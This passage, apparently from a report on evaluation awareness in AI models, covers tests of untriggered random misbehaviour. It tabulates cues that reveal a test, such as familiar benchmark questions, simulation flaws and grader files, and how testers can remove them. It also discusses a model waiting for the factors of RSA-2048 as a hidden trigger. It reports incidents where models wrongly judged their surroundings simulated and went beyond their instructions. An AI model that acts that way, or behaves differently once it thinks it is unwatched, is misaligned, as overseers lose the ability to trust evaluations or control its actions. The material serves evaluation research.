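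Anthropic also tested random misbehavior, which needs no trigger. It asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, 1% of the time. The model took the action only when the prompt supplied a random string or explained how to make one. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts, and neither did any other model tested.

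### Cues that testers could reproduce

No model in these studies relied on a cue that testers could not, in principle, reproduce or remove. Most of the cues were flaws in the tests.

| Cue | Source | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar benchmark question | *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* | Write new questions |
| Planned or unnatural phrasing | Li and colleagues | Start from real users' requests |
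| A task that seems deliberately impossible | OpenAI | Mix in tasks with solutions |
| Mistakes in a simulated environment | OpenAI, Anthropic | Improve the simulation or use real software |
| Files that suggest a grader | Hobbhahn | Keep the grader outside the test environment |

Some of these repairs are expensive, and a more capable model may notice smaller flaws. But a model that looks for signs of a test has a weaker trigger than one that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. It cannot confirm that it is in deployment just by finding no such signs, so a sufficiently realistic test can catch it. When OpenAI reviewed real traffic in which models had reasoned about graders or oversight, none of the confirmed examples showed awareness of being in deployment. The Astra system card also mentions real security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings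 were simulated, and then went beyond their instructions.

All of these studies would miss a model that was silently waiting for the factors, because none of the tests contained them. A tool that reads internal activity has a better chance of detecting such a model, if Christiano is right that waiting must leave traces. Anthropic's tool found unspoken awareness of tests and of wrongdoing in Mythos 5.1, but nothing the company considered a sign of significant misalignment. Nobody has yet shown that such a tool would detect a plan to wait.
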